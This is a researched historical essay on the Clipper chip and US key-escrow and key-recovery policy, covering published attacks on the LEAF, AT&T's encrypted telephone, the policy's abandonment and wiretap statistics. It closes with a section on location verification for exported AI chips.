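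NIST's argument about simpler alternatives is harder to dismiss, because somebody willing to install a patch could have installed another encryption program instead. Because such programs were available, the access feature would mainly catch people who made no effort to avoid it. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford University, told Markoff that the government was counting on this. He thought even some careful people would be caught, and gave the example of Oliver North, the security-conscious White House aide who overlooked the backup tapes of his e-mail during the Iran-Contra affair.

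### What a repair would have cost

A longer checksum would have made guessing far slower. At the speed Blaze measured, the average search would take:

| Checksum | Average number of tries | One card | 60 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 42 minutes | 42 seconds |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 5.2 years | 31 days |
| 64 bits | 18 billion billion | 22 billion years | 370 million years |

A 32-bit checksum would have been enough against a person using one card to send an e-mail, but it would have left a smaller margin of safety against someone with direct access to a chip. If direct access made each try a thousand times faster, the search would take a little under two days.

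Blaze considered enlarging the LEAF to 192 bits to fit a much longer checksum, but this would probably have required the government to redesign the chips, the protocols and the products that used them. He also described a way to stay within 128 bits, which came out of discussions with Bellovin. The LEAF would carry only 64 of the session key's 80 bits, freeing 16 for the checksum. Investigators would then find the missing 16 bits of the key by trying all 65,536 possibilities, which he estimated would take fast hardware a few seconds at most. This would have made the attacker's brute-force search longer while adding only a short one for the government, but it would still have required new chips.

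Slowing down the check would have been simpler but less effective. If each check took two seconds, a search on one card would take about 36 hours on average, but an attacker with 60 cards could cut that to about 36 minutes. Honest users would also have to wait two seconds for each connection.

To prevent evasion, the chip could instead have counted invalid LEAFs and shut itself down after too many. Blaze warned that an adversary could then disable an honest person's telephone by injecting noise into the line. Frankel and Yung raised the same objection and concluded that the remedy could make Clipper unsuitable for services that had to stay available, such as ambulance and police.

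None of these changes would have prevented LEAF feedback. A chip could refuse any LEAF it had generated, but then a person who encrypted a file could not decrypt it later on the same device. A rogue user could also get around the rule by buying two devices, one to make the LEAF and one to decrypt. Blaze's most drastic suggestion was to sell the devices only to trusted users. He doubted this could work, and it would have defeated the government's aim of making the chip widely available.

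### Pointing investigators to someone else's device

Yair Frankel and Moti Yung approached the LEAF from another direction. Blaze had shown that a user could send a false one. They asked whether a user could send a real one that belonged to somebody else, and found that this was possible because nothing tied a LEAF to the chip that had encrypted the message. They called the attack squeezing. It works as follows:

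1. The attacker holds an ordinary encrypted session with the victim, and so learns the session key and receives the victim's IV and LEAF.
2. The attacker opens a separate session with a third person, using the same session key.
3. In encryption mode, the attacker's chip would choose its own IV, which would not match the victim's LEAF. The attacker therefore puts the chip into decryption mode and loads the victim's IV and LEAF, which it accepts.
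4. In the mode these chips used, the cipher produces a stream of bits and combines it with the message by XOR, so encrypting and decrypting are the same operation. The attacker feeds in zeros, collects the stream and combines it with a new message.
5. The attacker sends the result with the victim's IV and LEAF. The third person's chip accepts them, because they are valid for that session key.

Frankel and Yung tested the substitution on two Clipper chips mounted on a board at GTE Laboratories. One chip produced a message carrying the other's LEAF, then accepted and decrypted the message. They did not stage the full attack with three people.

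Investigators who tapped the attacker's line would read the victim's serial number in the LEAF and ask the escrow agencies for the victim's unit key. That key would decrypt the attacker's message, so squeezing did not hide the conversation. But investigators would also hold a key to every call the victim's chip had made, even though the victim had only talked to the attacker. Frankel and Yung imagined a criminal group running a premium-rate telephone service to collect LEAFs from privacy-conscious callers. They also worried that a suspect could use a LEAF as a false alibi, claiming it proved his device had been somewhere else, and urged that courts be told that a LEAF could not prove this.

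The attack had practical limits. It was easiest where one side could choose the session key and send it to the other. A pair of AT&T telephones computed the key jointly, so the attacker could not force an honest third person's telephone to use the old key and would have needed an accomplice. The key and LEAF also had to be accessible outside the sealed device. The attack was more practical on computer networks and radio than on an ordinary telephone line.

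A variant called self-squeezing does hide the conversation, if both users take part. They agree on a session key and compute a second key from it. Each uses the chip to make a LEAF for the second key, but encrypts the conversation with the first. Before sending, each replaces the true LEAF with the one for the second key, and the receiver swaps in a valid LEAF before decrypting. An investigator sees a well-formed LEAF with a real serial number, obtains the unit key and recovers the second key, but decrypting the conversation with that key produces gibberish. The users can claim that they were sending random data to test their equipment.

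Blaze's feedback method visibly omitted the LEAF, so investigators who tapped the line could tell that the users were cheating. Self-squeezing removed this clue and caused no noticeable delay. It worked regardless of the checksum's length, and because it produced no invalid LEAFs, it would not trigger a chip designed to shut down after too many of them.

Frankel and Yung believed that better design could have prevented ordinary squeezing. The chips could have computed each session key from the identities of both parties, so that a LEAF from one pair of devices would not work for another. Preventing self-squeezing would require more of the chip, which would have to authenticate the sender, the receiver and the message before decrypting. They warned that checking every message would need a great deal of processing, and that the chip might be able to check only part of a live call.

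### What the attacks broke

A user could keep the government out of his own conversations, but none of the attacks let him listen to a stranger's. Some press reports overstated the extent of the damage. CyberWire Dispatch said the bugs were in Skipjack, but Blaze had not attacked the cipher, and Frankel and Yung assumed for their work that it was strong. The Independent was more accurate when it reported that a researcher had found out how to "jemmy shut the trap door".

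No one obtained keys from the escrow agencies either. The researchers worked with chips and had no access to the safes or the programming room, so their results do not show whether the stored keys were secure. Squeezing came closest to turning the system against an innocent user, but even then the attacker never received the victim's unit key, which the escrow agencies would have released to investigators under their normal procedure.

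Blaze thought that his techniques made users somewhat safer. A thief with a complete copy of the key database could decrypt the session key in a genuine LEAF, but a forged one would contain no session key to decrypt.

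## AT&T's encrypted telephone and Clipper's commercial failure

Hardly anyone outside the government ever owned a Clipper device to try these attacks on. AT&T's TSD-3600 was the first full product to use key escrow and, as Blaze recalls, the last. AT&T had designed it without escrow and added escrow at the government's request.

### From DES to Clipper

*Big Brother Calling*, a magazine review, describes the TSD-3600 as a box about the size of a paperback, with two buttons and a tiny screen. The owner pressed a red button to start encrypting. The devices at both ends then agreed on a session key, and each displayed four characters computed from it. The callers could read these aloud to compare them. If the characters differed, an eavesdropper might have agreed on a separate key with each device and be relaying the call between them.

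AT&T finished testing the telephone, which used DES encryption, in mid-1992. That November the Attorney General recused himself and left the FBI to deal with the company. FBI director William Sessions (1993) wrote in *Clipper Encryption*, a February briefing for the National Security Council, that AT&T would have made 10,000 of the DES telephones by 1 April. He described a plan for the government to buy 9,000 telephones fitted with Clipper at about $1,000 each. The briefing refers to modifying the existing devices, so most of the 9,000 were probably going to be converted DES telephones.

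Sessions argued that federal, state and local agents needed an easy-to-use secure telephone, especially for drug cases, and that AT&T's cost half as much as the kind they already had. Blaze describes the purchase as an incentive for AT&T to cooperate. Both motives may have been real. But according to Blaze's caption for the Flickr photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, most of the government's telephones sat unopened in storage for over ten years, so agents evidently needed them less than Sessions had suggested.

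When the White House announced Clipper in April 1993, AT&T announced a telephone that used it and recalled the DES version, which soon disappeared from the market. The replacement was late. AT&T advertised a telephone in The Wall Street Journal on 7 June, and Gilmore (1993), in a mailing-list post titled *AT&T Encrypting Phone Ad in WS Journal*, identified the one pictured as the Clipper model. *AT&T DES vs. Clipper phone security products* (1993) is a second-hand account by a member of the same list, who asked contacts inside AT&T in August what customers could buy. One contact told him that the NSA did not want DES in the device and that AT&T expected the Clipper version in September. In the meantime, the company was selling the telephone with two ciphers of its own.

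Blaze's caption lists five models, which differed in the cipher they used:

| Model | Cipher | Key length | Key escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | DES | 56 bits | No |
| F | AT&T's own, exportable | 40 bits | No |
| P | AT&T's own, for US customers | 56 bits | No |
| E | Skipjack, in a Clipper chip | 80 bits | Yes |
| S | Skipjack, or the F or P cipher | Depends on the other telephone | Only with Skipjack |

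The National Research Council describes a Clipper-only "Model C", which appears to be Blaze's Model E. It reports that all the models on sale in 1996 worked together, because two telephones selected a shared cipher at the start of each call. This cannot have been true of every pair, since a Clipper-only telephone and a Model F had no cipher in common. A Model S could make encrypted calls to either, but its calls to a Model F used AT&T's cipher, so the government's escrowed keys would not have helped an investigator decrypt them.

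### How many AT&T sold

AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of the telephones by early 1996, according to the National Research Council, which cites AT&T's literature and an AT&T employee. That total covers every model then on sale and does not separate government from private buyers, though the council says the Clipper-only model went mainly to US government customers.

The evidence on government purchases is fairly consistent. Sessions planned to buy 9,000 telephones, and the FBI did buy 9,000 to seed the market, according to the website Skoob's description of a book by the cryptography researchers Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau. CPSR (1994) noted in its newsletter of 15 February that its petition against Clipper had just passed 10,000 signatures, more than the government's estimated orders for chips.

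If the government bought 9,000 and AT&T's total includes them, other buyers bought between 1,000 and 6,000 telephones in about three years. Some of those had no Clipper chip, so private sales of the escrowed telephone were lower by an unknown amount. Blaze recalls that the government was the only major customer.

People on both sides of the Clipper debate had expected higher sales. CPSR's newsletter gave 70,000 as the anticipated number of Clipper purchases in 1994. Even if every encrypted telephone AT&T sold by early 1996 had contained the chip, the total would have been about a fifth of that. AT&T and Cycomm International also agreed to develop a Clipper-compatible attachment for Motorola's hand-held cellular telephones, due in spring 1996. The attachment probably never reached the market, since Blaze counts the TSD-3600 as the only full Clipper product.

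The government had more success creating demand for escrow within its own ranks. By 1995 the NSA had invited bids for 750,000 of the computer cards that contained the Capstone chip. The cards, which it had renamed Fortezza, were for a Defense Department messaging system, and the department could simply issue them to its staff.

### Polls, petitions and company opposition

Philip Elmer-DeWitt's March 1994 Time magazine article, *Who Should Keep the Keys?*, reported a poll of 1,000 Americans that Yankelovich Partners had conducted the week before for Time and CNN. Two-thirds thought it more important to protect the privacy of telephone calls than to preserve the ability of police to conduct wiretaps. When interviewers told respondents about the Clipper chip, 80 per cent opposed it.

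For a random sample of 1,000, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so chance cannot explain a majority this large. The wording of the question could have mattered more, because many respondents had probably never heard of the chip and their answers would have depended on how the interviewer described it. Respondents could also oppose the government's plan without wanting an encrypted telephone.

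CPSR's electronic petition gathered its first 10,000 signatures in two weeks, was growing by almost 2,000 a day in mid-February 1994 and had reached 45,000 by early March. That is at least three times the number of encrypted telephones of all models that AT&T sold by early 1996. The signers were self-selected internet users at a time when few Americans were online, so the petition is better evidence of how strongly opponents felt than of how common their view was.

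About two dozen companies and trade groups also opposed Clipper. Jim Burger, a lobbyist for Apple, told Elmer-DeWitt that "industry is unanimous on this", though AT&T was an exception. Some activists planned to boycott any company that used the chip.

The National Research Council found that AT&T did not hide the Clipper chip in its encrypted telephone but did not feature it in the product literature, so customers had to know to ask a well-informed sales representative about it. Adam Shostack (1994), in *Response to NAS Crypto Questions*, described a pair of the telephones on display at a hackers' conference that August. Their documentation did not mention Clipper but disclaimed responsibility if the government or anyone else tapped the owner's telephone. AT&T apparently did not think the chip would help sales. The lack of publicity also makes it harder to blame escrow for the telephone's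 poor sales, since customers who did not know about the chip could not have rejected the telephone because of it.

### Explanations for the failure

AT&T's sales suggest that there was little demand for encrypted telephones at that price, with or without escrow. Private customers bought at most a few thousand, and that total includes the models without escrow, whose poor sales can't be explained by distrust of escrow.

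But the comparison is a poor test of how escrow affected sales. Model F had a 40-bit key and a cipher that Blaze had heard was embarrassingly weak. Model P was stronger, but it too used a proprietary cipher. The DES version was the most likely to appeal to buyers who wanted security and distrusted the government, but AT&T recalled it before anyone could learn how well it would sell. Publicity about Clipper may also have put people off the whole product line. With so few sales and so many possible causes, nobody can work out how many customers escrow alone drove away.

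The price was an obstacle. The telephone cost $1,295 at launch, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023), and Shostack gives $1,300 for 1994. An encrypted call needed two telephones, so a first-time buyer had to spend about $2,600. But little of this was due to escrow. Sessions reported that the government would pay roughly $1,000 per telephone whether it contained DES or Clipper. A programmed Clipper chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum, or about 2 per cent of the retail price. Customers were mostly paying for the rest of the hardware, including a modem.

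The cost of hardware was a bigger problem for the government's wider plan, which was to get the chip into ordinary telephones, modems and fax machines. Encryption software cost almost nothing to copy, but staff had to program each Clipper chip under guard, and a manufacturer had to build it into a product. At 120 chips an hour, the rate of the programming equipment in 1994, programming a million chips would have taken about four years of 40-hour weeks, although the government could have added equipment.

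Free software already served some of these uses. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which people could download and use to encrypt their e-mail. Blaze argues that Clipper took something that was becoming inherently cheap and made it expensive again. He thinks the market would never have accepted this, even if the government had solved the trust and engineering problems.

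Crypto Museum goes further and blames free programs such as PGP for Clipper's early failure. This is more plausible for computers than for telephones. In March 1994, nearly a year after the Clipper announcement, Zimmermann was still working on a version of PGP for voice calls, so free software can hardly explain why the TSD-3600 sold slowly at first.

The market for secure telephones would probably have been small under any scheme. Diffie and Landau (2005) observe in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that encryption requires a large initial investment but provides little of its benefit unless nearly everybody has it. The first person to buy an encrypted telephone has nobody to call securely. Even somebody with a pair may seldom use them. Blaze obtained two of AT&T's early telephones for research and found that he rarely had a sensitive conversation to protect.

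The government had hoped to benefit from this effect. Elmer-DeWitt explained that if Clipper became the standard, anyone who bought a rival device might have an untappable telephone but nobody to call. But there were at most 15,000 Clipper telephones, so Clipper's own customers had much the same problem. Most of the government's 9,000 telephones stayed in their boxes. Using them would have eased the problem by giving the companies and local police forces that dealt with federal agents a reason to buy their own.

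Buyers abroad had a further reason to refuse Clipper, because U.S. government agencies would hold the keys. The National Research Council thought it highly unlikely that other governments would buy the chip for secure communications. Private customers could buy from suppliers in other countries. American computer companies depended heavily on foreign sales, so using a component that foreign buyers would not accept was a serious commercial risk.

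This probably discouraged computer manufacturers from adopting Clipper more than it reduced sales of the TSD-3600, since AT&T could offer foreign customers Model F. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed people involved in the policy and argue that the industry's fear of losing growth abroad was decisive in ending key escrow. Their argument concerns why officials gave up the policy, not why so few people bought the telephone.

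Blaze's discovery that users could defeat the access feature came too late to explain the initial lack of interest. It became public in June 1994, nearly 14 months after the Clipper announcement and three months after the Time poll. It also gave ordinary customers little new reason to avoid the telephone, because the attack did not let strangers listen to their calls. It may have mattered more to officials and manufacturers, who now had reason to doubt that escrow would provide the access for which they were accepting so much cost and criticism.

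The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had campaigned against the chip, later listed the flaws and "massive public opposition" on its website as reasons for the failure. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that key escrow would probably have failed even with a more robust mechanism. He points to the expense of hardware and the difficulty of protecting a growing database of users' keys.

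## From key escrow to key recovery, and why the policy was abandoned

The Clipper chip failed several years before the government gave up the policy behind it. In January 1995 an analyst told The Wall Street Journal that the chip was dead (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). AT&T still offered Clipper telephones in 1996, but by then officials had turned to schemes that needed no special chip. Until 1999 they kept looking for a way to guarantee investigators access to keys, and the export rules that ended the effort took effect in January 2000.

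### Software escrow with private key holders

In 1995 the administration proposed that software companies build escrow into their own products. A company could choose its own cipher, with a key of up to 64 bits. Government-certified private firms would hold the spare keys, instead of NIST and the Treasury. In return, the company could export the product under easier rules.

This addressed two complaints about Clipper. Nobody had to buy a chip or trust a classified cipher, and the executive branch no longer held the keys that its own investigators wanted. But the government gave up the tamper-resistant hardware that was supposed to stop users from disabling the escrow. That may be why it limited keys to 64 bits. The limit made little difference to an investigator who could get the key from its holder, but if users disabled the escrow, the NSA would have had a better chance of breaking their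 messages than with Skipjack's 80-bit key.

Opponents called the revised proposals "Clipper II" and "Clipper III". They doubted that the private holders could keep the keys safe, and saw no strong mechanism to stop them from abusing their position. In May 1996 Senator Conrad Burns, the sponsor of a bill against mandatory escrow, called the third version "a swing and a miss".

The Clinton Administration's *Administration Statement on Commercial Encryption Policy* (12 July 1996) promised a framework that industry would develop for use at home and abroad. "Trusted private sector parties" would hold the keys, and owners who lost a key could get it back from them. Each country would set its own rules for access, which was meant to make the scheme acceptable to foreign buyers who did not want American agencies holding their keys.

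Officials now spoke of key recovery rather than key escrow. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's interagency committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed it as something everybody would want, because people lose their keys. The July plan initially won little support from the computer industry, civil libertarians or privacy advocates, according to a report by Markoff relayed in a news brief from IEEE (1996), the engineers' professional body.

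### Key recovery as a condition of easier exports

In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys, such as those using DES, after a single government review if they promised to build and sell products with key recovery. The usual limit was 40 bits. Products that had key recovery could use keys of any length.

Under the offer, each licence lasted six months, and a company that showed no progress towards key recovery could lose it. After two years, the government would again refuse exports above 40 bits unless they had key recovery. The plan also moved the licensing of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but gave the Justice Department a veto over applications, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. Clinton ordered the transfer on 15 November.

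Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed a Key Recovery Alliance that October, and it grew to more than fifty. A member of Gore's staff said she thought the administration had "a critical mass of companies willing to work with us". But companies received immediate export relief for promising to develop key recovery, so it is hard to tell how many members meant to keep that promise. James Bidzos, who ran RSA Data Security, one of the founding members, wrote in The New York Times in September 1997 that key recovery was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He later told Jarvis and Martin that some members had wanted to help, while others had just not wanted to refuse outright.

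Other businesses opposed the policy openly. The computer industry association CCIA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology signed a letter asking Clinton to start again.

### The National Research Council's advice

Congress had asked the National Research Council for an independent study of encryption policy, which the council published in 1996, before Gore's October offer. The council's main recommendation was that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption. It warned that people could use many technical methods to get around a ban on unescrowed encryption, and that a ban would almost certainly raise constitutional problems over free speech.

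The council expected encryption to spread widely whatever the government did, and judged that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. It wanted the government to align policy more closely with market forces and to relax export controls gradually without eliminating them. Gore's plan relaxed the controls, but only in exchange for key recovery, for which there had been little market demand.

Officials had often defended their policy by citing secrets they could not share. The council concluded that the country could hold a reasonable debate without classified information, which weakened that defence. Marc Rotenberg, who led EPIC, told Jarvis and Martin that the study was very influential in Washington because people there saw it as authoritative and independent.

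### The risks of keeping everybody's keys

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Matt Blaze, Steve Bellovin and Whitfield Diffie, published the most detailed technical case against the policy. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) examined what any design would need to meet the government's requirements, whereas Blaze had earlier looked for a flaw in Clipper specifically. Investigators wanted to read messages without the user's knowledge, within two hours of a request and at any time of day. They wanted this for nearly all encryption, and for live communications as well as stored files.

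Few businesses needed the kind of key recovery system that investigators wanted. A company might want a spare key to its encrypted files in case an employee left, but it could keep one in a bank's safe deposit box. It had no reason to keep the key to a telephone call, because if that key failed, the callers could agree on another. The market would therefore not produce such a system, despite the claim that key recovery was a service to people who lost their keys.

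Abelson and colleagues argued that key recovery creates a new path to the plaintext that the user cannot control. Ordinarily an eavesdropper has to break the cipher or get the key from one of the people communicating, but with key recovery he can also deceive, bribe or rob the key holder. A company that manages its own spare keys can notice when somebody takes one without good reason. But the government wanted covert access, so the user, who has the most interest in spotting a theft, would not learn of it.

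The key holders would also be attractive targets. A thief could get the secrets of thousands of customers by breaking into a single key holder, instead of having to break into each customer's computer. Several commercial products encrypted session keys under a single public key that belonged to the key holder, so anyone who stole the matching private key could decrypt all of those session keys. Splitting keys between two holders, as Clipper had done, would reduce this risk but at least double the holders' costs, and somebody would still have to combine the parts quickly.

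Key recovery also weakened the protection of past calls. Two telephones can agree on a session key, use it for one call and then erase it, so a thief who later steals the key to another call cannot decrypt the earlier one. This property is called forward secrecy. With key recovery, a key holder keeps a way to recover the session key after the telephones erase it, so a spy who records a call in 1998 could decrypt it by breaking into the key holder's office in 2003.

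The system would also have been enormous. Abelson and colleagues counted more than 800 encryption products worldwide and over 17,000 law-enforcement agencies in the United States, and cited an estimate of 100 million internet users by 2000. Within two hours of each request, a key holder would have had to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, then recover the key and send it securely. No clerk could have known every officer who might ask. If officers had signed their requests electronically, a thief who stole one officer's signature key could have forged requests for many other keys.

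They thought a worldwide system might cost many billions of dollars, but gave no itemised estimate. Key holders would need secure equipment and trained staff around the clock. Customers would have to watch their key holder for years, in case it relaxed its security, went bankrupt or sold itself to a competitor.

In their 1998 revision, Abelson and colleagues responded to critics who said they had assumed a single central database. They argued that the same demands for speed, secrecy and wide adoption would create the same risks if many private firms held the keys. Critics also pointed out that the Key Recovery Alliance was already developing products. Abelson and colleagues replied that many of these served narrow uses, and that the government's export requirements covered whether authorised people could recover a key, but not whether products kept unauthorised people out.

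The argument is persuasive about a universal system, because as a system grows, more people have access and the stored keys become more valuable. But nobody had built a universal system, so the group could not measure how often thieves would succeed. It accepted that small systems were feasible and that some organisations already ran them. It also cited Clipper's flaws as evidence that key recovery is hard to design, but those flaws did not expose anyone's calls to strangers, so they are only indirect evidence about theft.

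### The law-enforcement case

Abelson and colleagues deliberately did not assess how much key recovery might help the police, which was the main point for officials. A classified FBI report from 1992 had warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". Police could still get a court order for a wiretap, but they would hear only noise.

Robert S. Litt, a deputy assistant attorney general, told a House subcommittee in September 1997 that lifting export controls for "uncertain commercial benefits" would be unwise (*Testimony of Robert S. Litt*). He argued that global key recovery could balance privacy, public safety and commerce, and that much of the world was coming to agree.

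Critics often objected that criminals could find unescrowed software. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency had worried much less about such programs than about products from large companies. It expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit, and few people used their programs. Strong encryption in a popular product would protect criminals who had never thought about wiretaps. This is a good answer, but it depends on nearly every large company cooperating, including foreign ones.

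### Opposition in Congress and abroad

The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill, introduced in the House in 1997 as H.R. 695, would have loosened export controls and barred the government from requiring key escrow. FBI director Louis Freeh instead suggested that all encryption products made in or imported into the United States should have key recovery features, although the administration insisted that its voluntary policy had not changed.

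The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how House committees then disagreed over the bill. On 11 September the Intelligence Committee added an amendment similar to Freeh's proposal, which turned a bill against mandatory key recovery into one that would impose it. On 24 September the Commerce Committee rejected a similar amendment. Neither SAFE nor the other encryption bills of the period became law, whether they favoured escrow or opposed it.

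The administration also failed to win over foreign governments, whose cooperation a worldwide system would need. In early 1997 it asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then had 29 members, to endorse key recovery. France and Britain supported the idea, but Britain backed away after a new government took office that year. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil-liberties grounds, and the OECD's final guidelines did not endorse key recovery.

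In October 1997, a month after Litt described a growing consensus, the European Commission rejected the American approach. It thought key recovery would harm privacy and electronic commerce and would probably not work. It warned that people who feared others could monitor their transactions might prefer to stay offline.

Without foreign support, American companies would have had to sell products with key recovery in countries where their competitors did not have to include it. The administration gradually dropped the requirement that exporters promise to develop key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that it would remove virtually all restrictions on exports of retail encryption products, regardless of key length. That left the government with nothing to offer companies in exchange for key recovery.

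### Explanations for the retreat

To study why officials gave up the policy, Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people and interviewed 11 in early 2021, including officials, company representatives, cryptographers and campaigners. Most said industry's warning about lost foreign sales was the main reason, or one of the main reasons. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He recalled that by late 1997 the general feeling in government was that encryption had already spread and there was little point in holding American companies back.

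William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, did not think the policy was abandoned for a single reason, but he recalled that everybody knew it could not work if companies refused to cooperate. He also thought it was better for foreigners to buy American encryption than products the government knew nothing about. Richard George of the NSA disagreed with the emphasis on industry and gave more weight to public anger over privacy and to court rulings against the export rules. In one of those cases, a federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that the Constitution protected encryption source code as speech.

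Industry's warning about lost foreign sales was effective whether or not it was correct. Baker thought companies might have sold escrowed products abroad by leaving the keys with each customer's government, but he said that nobody examined industry's claim closely and that nobody would have trusted a market study from the NSA. By 1998 there was some evidence for the claim, when an advisory subcommittee on encryption reported that American companies were forming partnerships with foreign suppliers, who added their own encryption to American programs.

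In a 2003 article that Jarvis and Martin discuss, Vandana Pednekar-Magal and Peter Shields put more weight on conflict between the White House and Congress. They argued that the administration retreated because it knew Congress would otherwise end the policy by passing SAFE. They also thought that strong support abroad might have persuaded Congress to accept the policy. Jarvis and Martin reply that their interviewees attached little importance to Congress and that SAFE might not have passed. The committee votes of September 1997 support their reply, since opponents of key recovery could not keep control of their own bill.

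The two accounts overlap more than this disagreement suggests. McConnell recalled that industry was very effective at building support in Congress, so the threat of legislation was one way companies put pressure on the White House. It is hard to separate the companies' influence from that of the politicians they lobbied using interviews conducted more than 20 years later.

The hardware cost that Blaze cites helps explain why the chip failed, but it explains much less about the failure of the later schemes, which could run in software. He also blames the danger of storing so many keys, which applied to both. Jarvis and Martin think such technical arguments had at most a minor effect on officials. Jim Dempsey, who worked on the issue at the Center for Democracy and Technology, gave the 1997 paper more credit. He told Jarvis and Martin that it stopped officials from simply asking the public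 to trust their expertise.

The explanation also depends heavily on when the policy ended. Jarvis and Martin place its end around late 1997. They discount the court cases partly because these were still unfinished, and Blaze's 1994 discovery partly because the policy lasted another three years. But in mid-1998 Abelson and colleagues still described export incentives for key recovery as current policy. Officials may have lost confidence in 1997, but they kept their main means of pressure until 1999, which gave the courts and Congress nearly two more years to influence them. Blaze's discovery may also have helped end the chip, even though the search for a replacement continued.

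The explanation based on foreign sales fits the later years best. Companies had opposed Clipper too, but the administration pressed on and revised its plans. By the end of 1997, it had failed to get the international agreement that would have answered the companies' strongest objection.

### What happened to wiretaps

At first, encryption caused investigators far less trouble than officials had feared. A law passed in 2000 required the annual federal wiretap report to include how often investigators encountered encryption and whether it kept them from reading the messages. Between 2001 and 2014, they encountered it in 147 of 32,539 wiretaps and failed to decrypt it in 15 of those, the first in 2012, according to the Mercatus Center (2016).

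Blaze, writing in 2011, cited the figures for 2010 as evidence that the worst fears had not come true. He argued that investigators had adapted, because the plaintext or the keys were usually available on some computer they could reach. But the official figures have since changed a great deal:

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Wiretaps that met encryption | Wiretaps investigators could not decrypt |
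|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

Investigators encountered encryption in about 0.2 per cent of wiretaps in 2010 and 30 per cent in 2025. In 2025, they failed to decrypt it more than nine times out of ten. EPIC's *Court Approved Wiretaps Reach a New All-Time High* (2011) gives the figures for 2010, and The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) gives those for 2015. The latest figures are from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* and the previous year's edition.

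These percentages are approximate. Prosecutors sent no data on 329 of the wiretaps that judges authorised in 2025, so the true share may be higher. JD Supra's *Warranted Wiretapping* quotes a 2021 Federal Judicial Center study, which found that each county prosecutor might interpret the reporting form differently. The count also excludes foreign-intelligence surveillance and cases in which investigators expected encryption and did not ask for a wiretap.

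A wiretap that investigators could not decrypt could still be useful, because a suspect may send encrypted messages and make ordinary calls on the same telephone. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, although judges authorised 24 per cent fewer wiretaps. Investigators can also search a seized telephone or get records from a company, but these statistics do not cover either method.

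Officials in the 1990s were therefore right that encryption would eventually block many wiretaps, although it took much longer than they expected. Baker told Jarvis and Martin in 2021 that the NSA had been right about criminals and terrorists. It is less clear that key recovery would have kept those wiretaps working, because suspects could have switched to foreign or modified software. The wiretap figures also do not count the thefts and frauds that strong encryption prevented in the meantime.

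## Location verification for AI chips: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Key escrow would have given investigators access to the content of people's communications. The AI chip control that has come closest to becoming law has a narrower purpose, which is to locate chips. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually import chips legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company then disappears. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has no reliable way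 to know where chips end up after the first export.

### How a timed reply limits distance

The usual proposal relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A check works as follows:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
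3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. The server calculates how far a signal could have travelled in that time and halves the result, because the signal had to go there and back.

Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 km a second, so:

```
Greatest distance there and back = 0.010 seconds × 300,000 km per second = 3,000 km
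Greatest distance to the chip    = 3,000 km ÷ 2 = 1,500 km
```

Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so if the whole route is fibre, the chip is within about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer because part of the route could be radio, which travels through air at almost the full speed of light. The real distance is probably well below either limit, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

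If the server is in Singapore and the chip belongs in a data centre just across the Malaysian border, a 10-millisecond reply is good evidence that the chip has not gone to China. Even at the speed of light, a signal could travel at most 1,500 km each way in that time, and all of mainland China is farther than that from Singapore. Shenzhen, where Transformer notes that market vendors openly sell banned Nvidia chips, is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

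A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, or it could be in Malaysia on a congested network. The verifier would have to try again or use another server.

A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Using a computer in Malaysia to forward the challenge to a chip in China would only lengthen the delay. The chip also could not sign a reply in advance, because the smuggler would not know the random number.

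The method is less precise than GPS, but GPS signals are too weak to reach inside data centres and are easy to fake. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, claims that timed replies can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). That would require a round trip of about half a millisecond, or 0.8 milliseconds if the whole route is fibre. Each extra millisecond can add as much as 150 km to the possible distance, so this precision would need a landmark server near every data centre and chips that sign their replies very quickly. Export enforcement usually needs less precision, because the verifier mainly needs to know whether a chip is in the wrong country. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that the method was precise enough for this.

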